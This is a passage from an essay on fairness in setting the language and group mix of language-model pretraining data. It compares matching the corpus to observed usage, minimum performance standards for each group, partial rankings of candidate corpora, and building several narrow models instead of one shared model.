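The theorem shows only that serious unfairness would arise in some population. It doesn't imply that all corpora are equally unfair, or that serious unfairness will arise among the applicants a company actually has. It also concerns yes-or-no decisions about people, while many complaints about training data are that the model misunderstands someone. A rule that is always right satisfies equalised odds in every population, because it makes no errors in either group. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that understands both Yoruba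 and English well.

Another result from Lechner and colleagues may be more relevant to choosing data. Adding a feature never reduces the harm a malicious user can do or takes away a fair option from a user who wants one. By analogy, text that teaches a model more about a religious minority could help a nurse care for members of that minority, but it could also help a landlord avoid renting to them. Whether adding such text is fair then depends partly on who will use the model and what safeguards are in place.

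### Actual use as the target

One reply to Anthis and colleagues is that a general-purpose model does have a target population, which is its users. A developer could look at what users ask for and in which languages, and set the shares of the pretraining data to match.

The difficulty is that people use a model less when it serves them badly. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Much of this gap exists because far fewer people in the South have internet access, not because of training data.

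*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares 147 countries and economies to isolate the effect of language. Where the dominant language has little text online, 9.9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points. Use in the countries with little text would thus have been about a fifth higher without the language barrier (95% interval 4% to 38%).

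That estimate is rough. Two of the four statistical methods they tried gave intervals that just included zero. They also assigned each country a single dominant language, which put Chad and Benin in the group with plenty of text, presumably because of French. But other ways of classifying the countries gave similar or larger effects.

People who do use a model may also switch languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analyzes 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free chatbot in 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know English. African languages were almost absent. On a multilingual exam, language models averaged 64.6% in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in African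 languages. Early users in Africa may have been unusually well educated, which would also increase their use of English, and models have improved since. Still, a developer who used these logs to choose training data would include almost no Hausa text, and would count a Hausa speaker who had given up on Hausa and switched to English as demand for English.

Matching training data to use can widen or narrow the gap between languages, depending on how strongly use responds to data. Suppose two languages have the same number of speakers, but one has 80% of the training data and the other 20%. After each round of training, the developer resets each language's share of the data to match its share of use. If the ratio of use between the languages equals the ratio of their training data raised to the power k, the smaller share changes as follows.

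| How use responds to data | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly (k = 0.5) | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| In proportion (k = 1) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Strongly (k = 2) | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

When use responds in proportion, every starting mix appears to match what people want. When it responds strongly, the neglected language soon disappears from the corpus. The true strength of the response, k, is unknown and probably varies. Daepp and Slaughter found that people seldom used a language until models scored about 65% in it, and that above this level use rose with scores. If better models caused the increase, the response is strong near that threshold.

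Use can also rise quickly when a model improves. Microsoft reports that the share of South Koreans using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. Anyone using earlier logs to estimate how many Koreans wanted an assistant would have arrived at too low a number.

Developers would have to interpret even perfect logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Standard categories hid local needs such as religion, translation and earning money online. A developer who matched the corpus to those categories could miss these needs even though they were in the logs.

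A developer could correct for the missing users by estimating how much each group would use the model if it worked equally well for everyone. This would be an improvement, but equal performance would then largely define the target. Developers can learn a lot from usage about what people need from a model, but it is a poor way to define whom the model should serve.

### A minimum for everyone

Another reply is to require the model to be good enough for each group, rather than equally good for all of them. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) explains why equality alone misses some injustices, using the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the cases. The judge treats the defendants equally, but they still have a complaint, because each had a right to a proper hearing however the others were treated. Similarly,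 an assistant that misreads prescriptions equally often in every dialect treats the groups equally but is still dangerous to all of them.

A minimum standard also requires less information about the population. Suppose a model scores 90 in English and 60 in Yoruba on questions about medicine labels. Its average could be anything between 60 and 90, depending on how many users speak each language. But if the minimum is 70 in each language, the model fails whatever the mix of users. The mix within a language can still matter, because an average for Arabic might be high even if results in Moroccan Arabic are poor.

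Nobody can set a minimum for every possible use, but developers could start with uses where failure does serious harm, such as understanding a medical question, a tenancy agreement or a flood warning. Raman and colleagues think providers should at least fix egregious problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

A standard of this kind is clear, though it may be impossible to meet. For a language with a few thousand pages of text, no mixture weight will produce a reliable medical assistant. A developer could still warn speakers that the model is unreliable in their language, and help create more text if they want it.

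A minimum standard seldom determines a single corpus. In the earlier two-group example, if neither group's loss may exceed 3, B's share can be anywhere between 44% and 89%, but no split meets a limit of 2.2. Setting the minimum also requires a value judgement, though people who disagree about equality may find it easier to agree on what counts as dangerously bad performance.

The reply is weakest where people compete. If every applicant for a job uses an assistant to write a cover letter, those whose assistant writes adequately will lose to those whose assistant writes brilliantly. An assistant that meets the minimum doesn't remove their complaint, because their chances depend on how they compare with other applicants.

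### Comparing corpora without an ideal

Fazelpour and Lipton propose giving up the search for a perfectly fair state. They draw on the distinction in political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and try to close the gap between it and ours. Non-ideal theorists start from actual complaints, ask what causes them and who is in a position to act, and treat any proposed solution as a hypothesis to test.

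They warn that closing a gap without understanding its cause can backfire. In one study, researchers trained a program to choose applicants for a graduate course in computer science without seeing their gender, but required it to admit men and women at equal rates. To meet the target, the program favoured applicants in subfields that already had more women, which penalised women applying in fields such as machine learning, where they were scarcest. A developer who adds song lyrics to a corpus to raise a dialect's share makes a similar mistake.

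On their view, theorems about conflicting definitions of fairness show that a single decision-maker can't remove every disparity at once in a world that is already unjust, not that fairness is impossible. A sample can't match a population on every variable either, as Chasalow and Levy pointed out, but one sample can still be better than another.

Suppose a developer trains the same model on three corpora and tests each version on questions from two groups of users.

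| Corpus | Group A's score | Group B's score | Average, groups counted equally | Average if A is 90% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 50 | 60 | 68 |
| Q | 72 | 55 | 63.5 | 70.3 |
| R | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | 76.5 |

Q is better than P for both groups and narrows the gap between them. A utilitarian, an egalitarian and someone who puts the worst-off first would all choose Q over P, without needing to know what an ideal corpus would contain.

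Q and R can't be ranked without a value judgement. Moving from Q to R raises A's score by 8 points and lowers B's by 10. If w is the weight on A's score, R has the higher weighted average when 8w is more than 10(1 − w), or when w is above 5/9 (about 56%). Someone who counts users equally would choose R if A makes up 90% of them. Someone who counts the groups equally, puts the worst-off group first, or requires at least 50 points for each group would choose Q.

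P and R can't be ranked by the scores alone either. The result is a partial ranking, in which only some pairs of corpora can be ordered. "Fairer than" can be well defined for those pairs even if no corpus counts as "the fairest".

This result is modest, and more so as the number of groups grows. If each group were equally likely to do better with either of two corpora, independently of the others, the same corpus would be better for both of two groups half the time. With ten groups, the same corpus would be better for all of them once in 512 comparisons. Real gains often occur together, as when DoReMi lowered the loss on all 22 sources, but with enough groups, at least one will usually do worse.

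A fourth corpus might give A 90 points and B 51. Both groups would score higher than under P, but the gap between them would nearly double, so someone who objects to inequality in itself could still prefer P.

The scores also have to be reliable. On a test of 200 questions, chance typically shifts a score near 70 by about three points, which is more than Q's advantage over P for group A. Starting from complaints also won't reveal every problem, because people who gave up on a model after one bad answer seldom write to the developer, so someone has to look for them.

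### Several models instead of one

If the problem is that one model has too many uses, developers could build several models with narrower uses. A Swahili health assistant has a specific purpose and a fairly clear population, so its developers can compare its data with the people it serves. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends something similar for practical reasons, arguing that developing countries will benefit more from cheap tools built for particular tasks and local languages than from trying to build the most advanced models.

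Variety also protects people from repeated mistakes. Raman and colleagues warn that when many companies build on the same base model, its biases can affect the same person in job applications, housing and education. Suppose three employers use separate models, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three reject a given good applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use one of these models and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is 20%.

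But someone must decide which groups get a model and how much to spend on each. If a company divides its budget between a French model and a Wolof one, the split raises the same questions as the mixture weights of a shared model. As in the example of the two advertisers, fairness within each model doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Each model might be as good as its budget and text allow, yet Wolof speakers could still get much worse medical advice than French speakers.

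Many people also belong to more than one of the groups that separate models would serve. A user in Dakar may mix Wolof and French in one sentence, and a lawyer who speaks African American Language at home may want help with both a contract and a family speech. If software chooses the model for them, it may rely on the kind of dialect classifier that performed badly when Deas and colleagues checked it. If users choose, they may reasonably pick the model with the most knowledge, which will usually be the one trained mostly on English.

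A model trained only on a small language would also lose the benefit of text in larger ones. Most developers of a Wolof model would therefore start from a shared base model and continue its training, and somebody would still have to decide each language's share of the base model's corpus.

Separate models let people closer to each use make some of the decisions, as Te Hiku Media did with its speech recogniser. They also give each decision a purpose that others can check it against. The shared base model would still have no single purpose, but its developers would only need to include enough of each variety for others to build on.
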